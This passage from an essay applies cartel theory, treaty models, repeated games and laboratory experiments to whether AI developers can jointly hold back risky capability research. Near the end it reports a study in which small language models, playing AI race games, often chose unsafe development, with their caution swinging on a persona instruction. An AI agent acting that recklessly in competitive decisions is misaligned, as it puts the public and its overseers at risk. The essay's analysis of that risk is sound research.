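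Under this alternative, if there were two developers, one could cut the risk from 56 percent to 14 percent or less by slowing to 0.06 percent research. If there were five, one could cut it only from 87 percent to between 81 and 85 percent, because its four rivals would speed up a little in response.

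## How many developers must hold back together

In most of the models so far, one developer's restraint removes less risk as the number of developers grows. It would be worth far more if it led other developers to hold back too. Without an outside enforcer, a group of developers will hold back together only if each is better off staying in the group than leaving it, or if the group can punish a member that stops holding back. In most models, both conditions are harder to meet when there are more developers.

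### Groups that no member wants to leave

Economists first studied this problem in cartels, groups of sellers that cut output to raise prices. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) set out what is now the usual test. A group is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. A group that meets both conditions is a self-enforcing coalition.

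Firms outside a cartel do better than its members, because they enjoy the higher price without cutting their own output. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1950 that the promoter of a merger can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". But when a member leaves, the cartel weakens and the price falls, which makes leaving less attractive. In a small cartel, this can be enough to keep everyone in. D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that some stable cartel always exists when the number of identical firms is finite. In their worked example, though, the stable cartel has only three members, even in an industry of hundreds of firms.

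A group can also lose by cutting back even if all its members keep their word. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, showed this with Cournot's model, in which rivals expand to fill part of the gap. If M of N equal firms act as one, N − M + 1 independent sellers remain. Each of n sellers in Cournot's model earns A²/(n + 1)², so the group gains only if

1/(N − M + 2)² > M/(N + 1)²

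The left side is what the group earns together, and the right side is what its members earned separately, both divided by A². Dunaway (2017), in *Horizontal Merger Paradox*, calculates that at least 80 percent of firms must join for the group to earn as much as its members did separately. With three or four firms, all must join. With five, a group of four only breaks even, and with ten, the group needs nine members.

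In Selten's *A simple model of imperfect competition* (1973), each firm first chooses whether to take part in cartel talks, without knowing what the others will do. Those that take part can agree on binding quotas, which every firm sees before deciding how much to sell. Outsiders expand less when the group's quota is fixed than when the group can still cut further, so six firms out of ten are enough for the group to gain, compared with nine in Salant's version.

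Even so, few firms in a large industry join the cartel. If A is 1, the most that the whole industry can earn is 1/4, or 1/(4n) for each of n firms. If one firm stays out, the others still sell 1/2 between them. The outsider's best response is to sell 1/4 at a margin of 1/4, which earns it 1/16. Since 1/(4n) is at least 1/16 only when n is four or less, a complete cartel can hold only in an industry of four or fewer firms. The paper's subtitle, "where 4 are few and 6 are many", refers to the probability that any effective cartel forms, which is 100 percent for two to four firms, 22 percent for five and about 1 percent for six.

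With five firms, each member of a four-firm cartel would earn slightly more than it could otherwise expect, but each would rather be the fifth firm, which earns twice as much. Selten assumed that nobody can break an agreement, so cartels in larger industries fail because firms refuse to join, not because members cheat. The dividing line between few and many firms depends on the model's simple demand and cost curves. The two to four developers at today's AI frontier would count as few, but the larger group a few months behind would not.

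### Why large agreements tend to achieve little

Environmental treaties are a closer comparison than cartels for restraint among AI developers. A cartel's members want a higher price, whereas cautious developers mainly want a lower risk of catastrophe, and their restraint also benefits developers that don't hold back, just as countries that cut pollution benefit those that don't. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

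*The economics of international agreements* (1995), a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, sets out the simplest version of the model. To apply it to developers, suppose each unit of restraint by any developer is worth 1 to every developer, and a developer gives up q²/2 to supply q units. A developer acting alone supplies 1 unit. In a group of k, each member counts the benefit to all k members and so supplies k units.

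If a member leaves, it supplies k − 1 fewer units, and each of the k − 1 remaining members supplies one fewer. Total restraint therefore falls by 2(k − 1), while the leaver saves (k² − 1)/2. Its net gain from leaving is

(k² − 1)/2 − 2(k − 1) = (k − 1)(k − 3)/2

This is zero for a group of three and positive for any larger group, so no stable group has more than three members, however many developers there are.

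| Developers | Members of the largest stable group | Share of the possible joint gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 3 | 45% |
| 10 | 3 | 12% |

The limit of three is specific to these formulas. FAO reports that with other cost and benefit curves, the stable group can range from no countries to all of them. But it also reports that when there are many countries, nearly all sign only if the agreement changes little.

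Barrett (1998) explains why in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, using a game in which each country either cooperates fully or not at all. The payoffs from the earlier two-developer game fit this model: a developer that holds back loses 3, and every developer, itself included, gains 2. If two developers hold back together, each gets 1. If one of them stops, the other would get −1 by continuing alone, so it stops too and both get 0. If three hold back, each gets 3. If one of the three stops, the other two still do better by continuing, and the one that stopped gets 4 instead of 3. So only two developers hold back, even in a field of ten where each would get 17 if they all did.

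If each developer's restraint is worth only 0.4 to every developer, a group needs eight members before holding back is worthwhile (8 × 0.4 − 3 = 0.2). Eight of the ten then hold back, because if any one of them stopped, restraint would no longer be worthwhile for the other seven. Each of the eight gains only 0.2, and even if all ten held back, each would gain only 1.

Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the cuts were deep. But FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* concludes that the treaty may not have achieved much more than countries would have done anyway. A US government analysis from 1988 estimated that the United States would gain $1,373 billion by making the cuts alone, at a cost of $21 billion. Similarly, developers would find it easiest to agree on precautions that each already has good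 reason to take.

A less demanding agreement can attract more members. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) drops the assumption that members do everything that would benefit the group. In its model, coalitions can be large and can grow over time, but broad agreements are shallower and shorter-lived than narrow ones.

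### The threat of retaliation

Developers that compete year after year can also keep each other restrained by threatening to abandon their own restraint. In the harshest version of this threat, called a grim trigger, all developers hold back until one stops, and then none ever holds back again.

Let C be a developer's payoff per period while all hold back, D its payoff in the period when it alone breaks ranks, and P its payoff in each period after restraint collapses. A period is the time that rivals take to notice and react. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of payoff next period. Holding back for good is worth C/(1 − δ), and breaking ranks is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore lasts only if

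δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

Suppose n sellers of the same product share a monopoly profit of 1 by all charging a high price, so C is 1/n. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole market, so D is 1. In the price war that follows, nobody makes a profit, so P is 0. The threshold is therefore 1 − 1/n.

In Cournot's model, sellers choose quantities and a cheat gains less. With A equal to 1, C is 1/(4n) and P is 1/(n + 1)². While the others keep to their quotas, the cheat's best response earns it D = (n + 1)²/(16n²). Substituting these values gives a threshold of

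(n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n)

The next table adds the treaty model from the FAO study and the simple restraint game.

| Lowest δ that sustains restraint | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price competition | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cournot competition | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Treaty model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Simple restraint game | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

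When developers share a fixed market, each has a smaller share in a larger group and so has more to gain by cheating. When they share a public good, each developer in a larger group also has more to lose if restraint collapses. In the simple game, a developer that abandons restraint always gains 1 unit at first, but then loses 1 unit per period if there are two developers and 17 units per period if there are ten. Developers in a large group therefore need less patience to maintain restraint, as long as they all believe that the others will abandon it if one does.

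With many developers, though, they probably shouldn't believe the threat. After a breach, all of them would be better off forgiving it and starting again, and they know this in advance. Barrett therefore considers only punishments that the other members would want to carry out. If a cheat makes amends by holding back alone for a period, the others each get 2 in the simple game during that period. If all n developers resumed restraint at once, each would get 2n − 3. With two developers that is 1, so the victim prefers to punish. With three it is 3, so the victims prefer to forgive. With these payoffs, believable threats can sustain full restraint among at most two developers, however patient they are, which is the same limit as for the stable coalition.

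AI developers also may not expect the game to last long. If there is a 30 percent chance each period that somebody wins the race, δ can't exceed 0.7. That is high enough to sustain cooperation among three firms competing on price, but not among five. A developer that expects its next model to settle the race has no reason to fear retaliation.

### Violations that rivals cannot see

Retaliation works only if rivals notice a breach, and breaches are harder to notice in a large group. If one developer secretly does 20 percent more capability research than it promised, total research rises by 10 percent when there are two equal developers but by only 2 percent when there are ten. Rivals could easily mistake a 2 percent rise for normal variation. An honest developer also knows who caused an unexplained rise if it has only one rival, but not if it has nine.

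False alarms also become more common as the number of developers grows. Suppose each honest developer has a 3 percent chance each month of looking like a cheat, and any alarm ends the agreement. Restraint would last 17 months on average with two developers, but less than four with ten. The group could prevent some false alarms by ignoring weak evidence, but then a real cheat could go further before anyone reacted. Inspections could solve the problem, though ten developers need more of them than two, and each has to trust the inspectors with its secrets.

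### Racing or pacing under a shared danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, includes a risk that the cartel models leave out: a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. Each of the two firms can choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk the disaster. If both stay exactly at the threshold, which the paper calls pacing, there is no risk.

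A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate β when its rival's does. A firm that paces advances at a fraction g of full speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one paces, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because its rival races either way. The outcome depends on how the danger compares with these two amounts. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, they are 0.5 and 1, and they divide the range of danger into three regions if the hazard rate beyond the threshold is constant.

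- **Below 0.5, the firms race.** Each would rather race even if its rival were willing to pace with it for good.
- **From 0.5 to 1, they may race or pace.** Both prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each will race if it expects the other to. The threat of an endless race can keep them pacing.
- **Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.** This is the region in which a leader gains from slowing down alone for a while.

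Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm gives up less by keeping to the threshold. If g rises from ½ to ¾, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5. At a hazard of 0.4, the firms could then sustain pacing, which they could not do before. A developer that publishes useful safety methods might therefore do more to make joint restraint possible than one that only slows down.

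A firm can also get some protection by pausing alone. Suppose two firms are level at the safety threshold and one stops. Its rival now controls the frontier, but a disaster would destroy the rival's profits too, so it has a reason to wait for safety research before going further. Fudenberg and Koh repeat this argument, with the firms taking turns to pause, to derive a minimum payoff that each firm can secure in any equilibrium. Very risky paths would leave at least one firm with less than this minimum, so the result limits the probability of disaster by any given date. The limit holds only if safety research advances at more than half of the firms' top speed and the firms discount the future heavily enough.

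The lag between building a model and deploying it can hide a cheating developer's lead, but it undermines restraint less when the danger is greater. In the example with boundaries of 0.5 and 1, the longest lag at which pacing can survive is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Pacing can survive any lag when the hazard is above 1, and it fails even with a very short lag when the hazard is below 0.5. When there is a lag, racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard level, so greater danger does not guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by opening their internal research to monitoring by an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

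All of these results are for two firms. *Racing to Ruin* covers more than two, but only when a firm that stops can never restart. Nobody has worked out the three regions for more than two firms with reversible pauses. Pausing alone probably protects a firm less when there are three firms, because the other two are still competing with each other, as in Gan's model. Each may fear a disaster and still expect the other to continue.

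### Teams that stay safe only while others do

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model in which teams copy whatever has worked well for others, rather than calculating their best move. Some teams always take precautions, some never do, and some start out careful but skip precautions after any round in which another team skipped them. A team that skips precautions moves s times as fast, but it may suffer a setback that makes it lose everything.

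When the race is short and the final prize dwarfs other income, teams do better collectively by being safe if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s. If s is 1.5, that is 33 percent. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if the chance is above

1 − 1/(N × H × s)

where N is the number of teams and H is the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N. The threshold is 78 percent for two teams, 88 percent for three, 94 percent for five and 98 percent for ten. A larger group is more likely to include at least one reckless team, which then wins unless it suffers a setback. Teams that are careful only while others are have the same threshold as teams that are always careful, because by the time they react, the reckless team is already ahead.

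Conditional teams do much better in a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize. Without outside monitoring, they spread when the chance of a setback is higher than the cost of precautions divided by the total market income in each round. If precautions cost 1 and the market is worth 6, that threshold is about 17 percent, whether there are two teams or five.

In the model, random groups drawn from a population of 100 teams race each other repeatedly. A few AI developers in a single race would have far fewer chances to learn by imitation. In the main version, a setback also hurts only the reckless team. Han and colleagues find that the thresholds for a short race stay the same if the other teams suffer too, but they did not model harm to the public. A catastrophe that affected everyone would make precautions worth taking at a much lower risk than 33 percent, but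 it would not make reckless teams any less likely to win.

### Pledges that depend on what others do

Developers could try to avoid going first by pledging to hold back if k others do. In the simple game with ten developers, suppose each can sign a binding pledge that takes effect only if all ten sign. Signing carries no risk, because nobody has to hold back if anyone refuses. If the other nine have signed, the last developer gets 17 by signing and nothing by refusing. Any single refusal would void the pledge, so every developer has a reason to sign, however many there are.

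The pledge fails if developers doubt that one refusal would end the plan. If one developer refused, the other nine could make a new agreement and still get 15 each, while the one that refused would get 18. A developer that expects this will refuse. As with punishment, the threat to end the plan is believable only if the remaining developers would lose by going ahead, which in this game happens only in a group of two.

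The risk of a veto also grows quickly with the size of the group. If each developer has an independent 90 percent chance of being willing to sign, a pledge that requires every developer to sign takes effect 73 percent of the time with three developers and 35 percent with ten. If only eight of the ten must sign, the chance rises to 93 percent. But a developer that expects eight others to sign will prefer to stay out, and if several reason this way, the pledge fails even though enough were willing to sign.

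Such conditions have worked in small groups. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and the United Kingdom (for Canada) banned the hunting of fur seals at sea. FAO reports that if the parties could not agree on a remedy for a violation, any one of them could end the whole treaty with nine months' notice. The threat was believable because a return to open hunting would have hurt all four. Japan and Canada also received a share of the seals caught on land, which gave them a reason to stay in the treaty besides the other parties' restraint.

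Informal pledges can produce no restraint even when every developer is willing to hold back. If each developer says it will hold back once the others do, they can all keep their word whether all of them hold back or none do. Suppose two developers will each hold back once one other has, a third once two others have, and a fourth once three others have. None of them will start, but if one of the first two holds back anyway, the other will follow, then the third, then the fourth.

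In that case, if one developer holds back unconditionally, the other three eventually do too. But if the other three are waiting for 2, 2 and 3 developers to hold back before they do, the first remains the only one holding back. A developer deciding whether to go first therefore needs to know how many others each rival is waiting for, and a rival that hopes to avoid holding back has a reason to overstate its number.

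## Laboratory experiments on group size and restraint

In most of the models so far, participants work out what serves them best and expect everyone else to do the same, but real people often do neither. Since the 1960s, economists and psychologists have paid volunteers, mostly students, to play simple versions of these games. Some have changed only the number of players, which nobody can do with AI developers.

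### Giving to a group account

In the usual public-goods experiment, each member of a group receives some tokens and splits them between a private account, which pays only that member, and a group account, which pays everyone equally. The marginal per capita return is what a member gets back from a token in the group account, as a fraction of what it would have earned in the private one. At a return of 0.30, each cent a member gives up pays everyone in the group, including the giver, 0.3 cents. The giver loses money whenever the return is below 1, but the group as a whole gains if the return multiplied by the number of members is above 1.

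As a group grows, each member's return from a gift may stay the same, so that the gift does more good in total, or the gift's total value may stay the same and be shared among more people, so that the giver's own return shrinks. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, varied both the return and the group size to separate these cases. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, added groups of 40 and 100, in 87 experiments with 1,908 students. Most of these experiments lasted ten rounds and rewarded students with extra course credit.

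The table shows the average share of tokens that students gave. The averages come from *Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013), which went back to the original data.

| Members | Return to each member | Value of a token to the whole group | Share given, 1988 | Share given, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 13% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3 | 29% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.30 | 12 | – | 44% |
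| 100 | 0.30 | 30 | – | 40% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 50% | 43% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 46% | 44% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 30 | – | 39% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 75 | – | 38% |

When each member's return on a token given to the group stayed at 0.30, giving rose as groups grew from 4 to 10 members. When the return stayed at 0.75, group size made no clear difference. When the return fell from 0.75 to 0.30 as groups grew from 4 to 10, a token given was still worth 3 to the group as a whole, but giving fell by about two fifths. Selfish players would have given nothing in any of these groups.

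Frontier developers could each add a small risk of their own, in which case the return on one developer's restraint hardly changes as the field grows. They could instead divide a fixed total risk, in which case the return shrinks unless precautions also become cheaper. Olson's pessimism about large groups fits the second case much better.

Isaac and colleagues suggest that large groups may have done well at the low return because each member had to give less for a contributor to break even. A member who gives one token at a return of 0.30 loses 0.70, and breaks even if the others give 2.33 tokens between them. That takes 0.78 of a token from each of the others in a group of four, but only 0.02 in a group of 100. To test the idea, Isaac and colleagues cut the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, where each of the others would have to give 0.83 of a token. Giving then faded much as it had in small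 groups.

By the same arithmetic, restraint is harder in a small field. At a return of 0.30, at least four developers have to hold back for any of them to break even, which is every developer in a field of four but fewer than half in a field of ten.

Giving also declined more slowly when students had more rounds ahead of them. In groups of ten with a return of 0.30, it fell from 58 to 7 percent over 40 rounds, and from 51 to 19 percent over 60. The slower decline suggests that some students were giving to influence the others. However, the 60-round figures come from a single group, whose members had played several times before.

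### Groups as small as the frontier

The frontier has perhaps two to four developers, and the experiments in the table began at four. Nosenzo and colleagues ran a similar game with 364 students in groups of two, three, four and eight. At a return of 0.75, pairs gave 72 percent of their tokens, groups of three gave 55 percent, groups of four gave 65 percent and groups of eight gave 49 percent. At 0.30, groups of eight gave more than groups of four, 23 percent against 11. (Pairs and groups of three face no dilemma at that return, because even the group as a whole loses by giving.)

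At the high return, groups of every size began by giving between 71 and 77 percent, but giving fell faster in larger groups. One explanation is the "bad apple" hypothesis, in which many people cooperate only as long as everyone else does. If one person in five never cooperates, the chance that a group contains no such person is 64 percent for a pair and 17 percent for a group of eight. This resembles Han's model, in which teams that are careful only while others are careful do badly when any member of the group is reckless.

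The difference between pairs and groups of eight is unlikely to be due to chance. Groups of three gave less than groups of four, but that difference could easily be due to chance, so the order of the sizes in between is less certain. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect more restraint from two developers than from eight, but it doesn't show that a third or fourth developer makes a predictable difference.

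Nosenzo and colleagues also review older experiments with prisoner's dilemmas, which are games like the earlier one between two developers. In some of these, cooperating had the same private loss and the same total benefit to the group at every group size. Larger groups cooperated less, as in the case where more people share a fixed benefit.

### When the least careful member sets the outcome

For weakest-link risks, the classic experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned, in dollars,

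0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose an effort of 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10 (Crawford, 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*). Nobody gains by undercutting the others, so a player's only reason to choose a low effort is the fear that someone else will.

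| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people | 72% chose the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| The same people, with effort free | 96% chose the highest effort by the fifth round |
| The same people, with effort costly again | 84% chose the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Fixed pairs from the same pool | 90% chose the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs with a new partner every round | No clear trend |

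Many of the people who reached the highest effort in pairs had earlier dropped to the lowest in a large group, so their personalities can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that players in larger groups need more confidence in each of the others. Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will choose either 7, the highest effort, or 1, the lowest. Choosing 7 then has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. The player therefore needs to be 50 percent confident in a single partner, 79 percent confident in each of three others, and 95 percent confident in each of 15 others.

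These results support the weakest-link theory and add a second reason why larger groups are less reliable. In Varian's model, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort burdensome. In these experiments, everyone faced the same payoffs and wanted the same outcome, but large groups still failed because their members doubted one another. Four developers who all wanted strong security could fail in the same way if each would pay for it only when the others did.

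The pairs did well only when they stayed together. A player with a fixed partner could choose a high effort, wait for the partner to notice, and benefit in the next round. AI developers are more like fixed pairs in this respect, because they face the same rivals year after year. Making effort free also solved the coordination problem, even in the large groups. This suggests that cheap shared security tools could reduce a weakest-link risk more than one developer spending heavily to set an example. But the experiment tested only pairs and groups of at least 14, so its results don't show how quickly coordination breaks down as a third, fourth and fifth player join.

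### When one volunteer is enough

Sometimes a group needs only one member to act. The paper *Let George Do It* gives the example of a hazard that goes unreported because everyone expects someone else to call. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this problem as a game in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. In the game, each member of a group of n gains V if at least one member volunteers. Each volunteer loses c, and a second volunteer adds no further benefit.

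In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each member volunteers with probability p and, like a developer whose rivals might each release a model, is pivotal with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). Members are willing to leave the decision to chance only if the expected gain equals the cost:

V(1 − p)^(n−1) = c

If volunteering costs a quarter of what it brings each member, this gives the following predictions.

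| Group size | Chance that each member volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

The theory therefore predicts that larger groups fail more often, even though they have more potential volunteers. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, tested this with groups of different sizes. As predicted, each person volunteered less often in larger groups. But contrary to the prediction, larger groups failed less often.

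Goeree and colleagues explain this by adding random variation to people's choices. In a large group, somebody is likely to volunteer even if the payoffs don't favour it. Suppose people in pairs volunteer half the time and people in groups of ten volunteer a quarter of the time. Nobody volunteers in 25 percent of pairs and 6 percent of groups of ten. One person's decision also matters less in the larger group, because the chance that nobody else volunteers is 50 percent in a pair and 8 percent in a group of ten.

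This game fits publishing a safety method or warning the public about a danger, where one developer is enough, but not withholding a dangerous capability, which works only if every developer does it. The result is therefore mildly encouraging about whether somebody in a crowded field will raise an alarm, but it gives no reassurance that dangerous capabilities will be withheld.

### Restraint between sellers

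In a market, restraint means selling less than one profitably could. In *Two are few and four are many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler had students act as sellers in Cournot's model, with two to five firms in each market. The firms could not make agreements. Pairs often sold less than the equilibrium quantity, which raised their joint profit. Markets with three firms came close to the equilibrium. Firms in markets of four or five never colluded, and some of these markets sold more than the equilibrium quantity.

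In the earlier market with A = 48, joint profit is highest when the firms sell 24 units in total, while the equilibrium total is 32 with two firms, 36 with three and 38.4 with four. Two firms that partly trust each other might sell 28. Four firms have more to gain from restraint than two, but in the experiment they restrained their output less.

The drop in collusion between two and three firms is sharper than the theory of retaliation suggests, since in Cournot's model three sellers need only slightly more patience to collude than two. Sellers in the laboratory probably struggled more with coordinating without talking than with impatience, because a seller who sees total output rise can't easily tell one rival to cut back without also punishing the other. Selten's dividing line was higher, between four firms and six, but the firms in his model could sign binding quotas.

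Experiments in which firms set prices show a similar pattern. Nosenzo and colleagues describe one by Henrik Orzen, who found that prices were more collusive with two firms than with four, although the standard theory predicted higher prices with more firms. These experiments are the best guide to restraint that would send an AI developer's customers to a rival, such as delaying a release, but they don't include any danger that the firms share.

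### A disaster that hits everyone

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues put participants in groups of six and gave each person €40. Each group had to pay €120 into a common fund over ten rounds. If it fell short, there was a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance, depending on the group, that all its members would lose the money they had kept.

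If a group shared the burden equally, each member would pay €20 and keep €20 for certain. If nobody paid, each member would keep an average of €4 at a 90 percent risk of loss, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Five of the ten groups facing a 90 percent risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that greater danger makes joint restraint possible but does not guarantee it, since half the groups at 90 percent failed even though paying was plainly in everyone's interest.

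These groups knew exactly how much they needed to give. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when groups don't know this. Their groups had ten members, who could propose a group target and announce what they planned to give. When members knew the threshold, most groups gave enough to avoid the disaster, and uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference. When members knew only that the threshold lay somewhere in a wide range, cooperation collapsed.

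Uncertainty about the threshold turns a situation in which one person may be pivotal into an ordinary public-goods problem. Suppose ten people will each lose €15 if their total giving falls short of a threshold, and each unit of giving costs €1. If the threshold is exactly 150 units and the others have given 149, whoever gives the last unit avoids losing €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each unit given within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the giver, which is less than the €1 it costs.

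AI developers face the uncertain version, since nobody knows how capable a model can become before it is too dangerous to build. If the experiment is a guide, research that narrowed down where the danger begins could make restraint much easier to agree on, while more evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be could help less. The two experiments show how the kind of danger affects cooperation, but neither varied the size of the group, so the effect of group size remains theoretical.

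### Racing to build AI

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment that framed the choice between safe and unsafe development as an AI race. The analysis covers 338 people recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, a company that chose Safe moved one step forward, while one that chose Unsafe moved 1.5 steps and earned more. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each time. When it ended, the company in front won a prize of 100, which the two shared if they were level.

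Unsafe choices put the winner at risk of a setback that wiped out all its earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Even when the maximum was 90 percent, choosing Unsafe once could raise a company's expected earnings. In a nine-round race, two companies that always chose Safe would earn 59 each. If one of them instead chose Unsafe once, it would win the whole prize with a 10 percent risk of a setback, and would earn about 99 on average.

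Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players were not. People's general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict how they played either. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In a level race, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

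The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a round in which a player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, a larger lead was associated with slightly higher estimated odds of an unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not prove that a rival's move or a lost lead causes the next choice.

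If the imitation is real, it supports Sugden's account of reciprocity over the models in which rivals cancel one another's restraint. But every race had two companies, and the setback hurt only the company that took the risk, so the experiment does not show how restraint would change with more companies or with a catastrophe that harmed them all.

A follow-up in August, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), added more companies but replaced the people with language models. Two of OpenAI's small models played races of three, four and five companies, each against copies of itself. The table gives the share of unsafe choices.

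| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither rate rises steadily with the number of companies, though one might expect it to, because breaking a tie for first place gains a company more in a larger group. Its share of the prize rises from a half to the whole with two companies, and from a fifth to the whole with five. The payoffs in each round also change with group size. If every company chooses Safe, each earns 1 per round with two companies, 0.33 with three and nothing with four, and loses 0.20 with five, because they divide the same market while each pays the full cost of safety. Because of these payoff changes, and because larger groups receive longer instructions, Pham and colleagues do not treat the differences as a pure effect of group size.

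Falling behind also had an uneven effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it led. When instructed to act as a risk-loving character, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 percent) than when leading (63 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because companies that often choose Unsafe are more likely to be in the lead.

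Such instructions affected play far more than the number of companies did. Across seven models, changing the character from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, while changing the number of companies never shifted either model's unsafe play by more than 11 points. In a separate check, another small model recalled the rules almost perfectly but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence about how companies would react to more rivals. It may be more informative about AI agents that companies put in charge of competitive decisions, whose caution could depend heavily on a sentence in their instructions.

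### From students to companies

These experiments are most useful for comparing group sizes. If pairs behave differently from groups of eight under identical rules, the number of players is the most likely reason, and no study of real industries can isolate that effect as cleanly. The percentages don't transfer to AI developers, because a student giving away 40 percent of 50 tokens is weak evidence of what share of revenue a developer would give up.

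Players in these experiments had little money at stake. Nosenzo and colleagues' students earned about £12 on average, and Crawford puts the most a player could earn in a typical weakest-link session at $35.30. A developer that delays a model for six months may give up billions of dollars, so a wish to be fair could influence it much less. But a real catastrophe would harm the developer's staff far more than losing the savings from a ten-round game would harm a student, which could make the staff more careful than the students were.

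Unlike most of the players, companies can also negotiate, sign contracts, hire inspectors and lobby for a common rule, which should make restraint easier in a small field. But a company's safety team may want to wait for a rival to reciprocate while its sales team wants to ship, and outsiders see only what the company does.

The public-goods experiments also can't measure displacement. A selfish player in those games does best by giving nothing, however much the others give, so the games lack the offsetting that occurs in the model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian. The experiments are therefore useful for judging whether people restrain themselves, but much less useful for judging how much of one developer's restraint its rivals would cancel.

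Participants in these games also can't go out of business. A student who gives too much goes home with a little less money but can still participate fully in every round. A company, however, can lose investors, staff and customers to less careful rivals if it gives up too much, and it may then have to abandon its restraint even if its directors want to continue.

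## Industry self-regulation and shared resources in practice

Some companies and fishing crews have restrained themselves for decades without being legally required to. American nuclear operators, never more than several dozen, have run their own strict safety scheme since 1979. A scheme with well over a hundred chemical companies did little to reduce pollution. The contrast suggests that small groups regulate themselves better, but the two industries also differed in how much their members competed, who inspected them and what happened to companies that did badly.

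### Chemicals: a promise without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the American public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and required every member to take part. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. For example, companies had to keep reducing their waste, but the codes didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox (2000) examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for breaking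 the codes.

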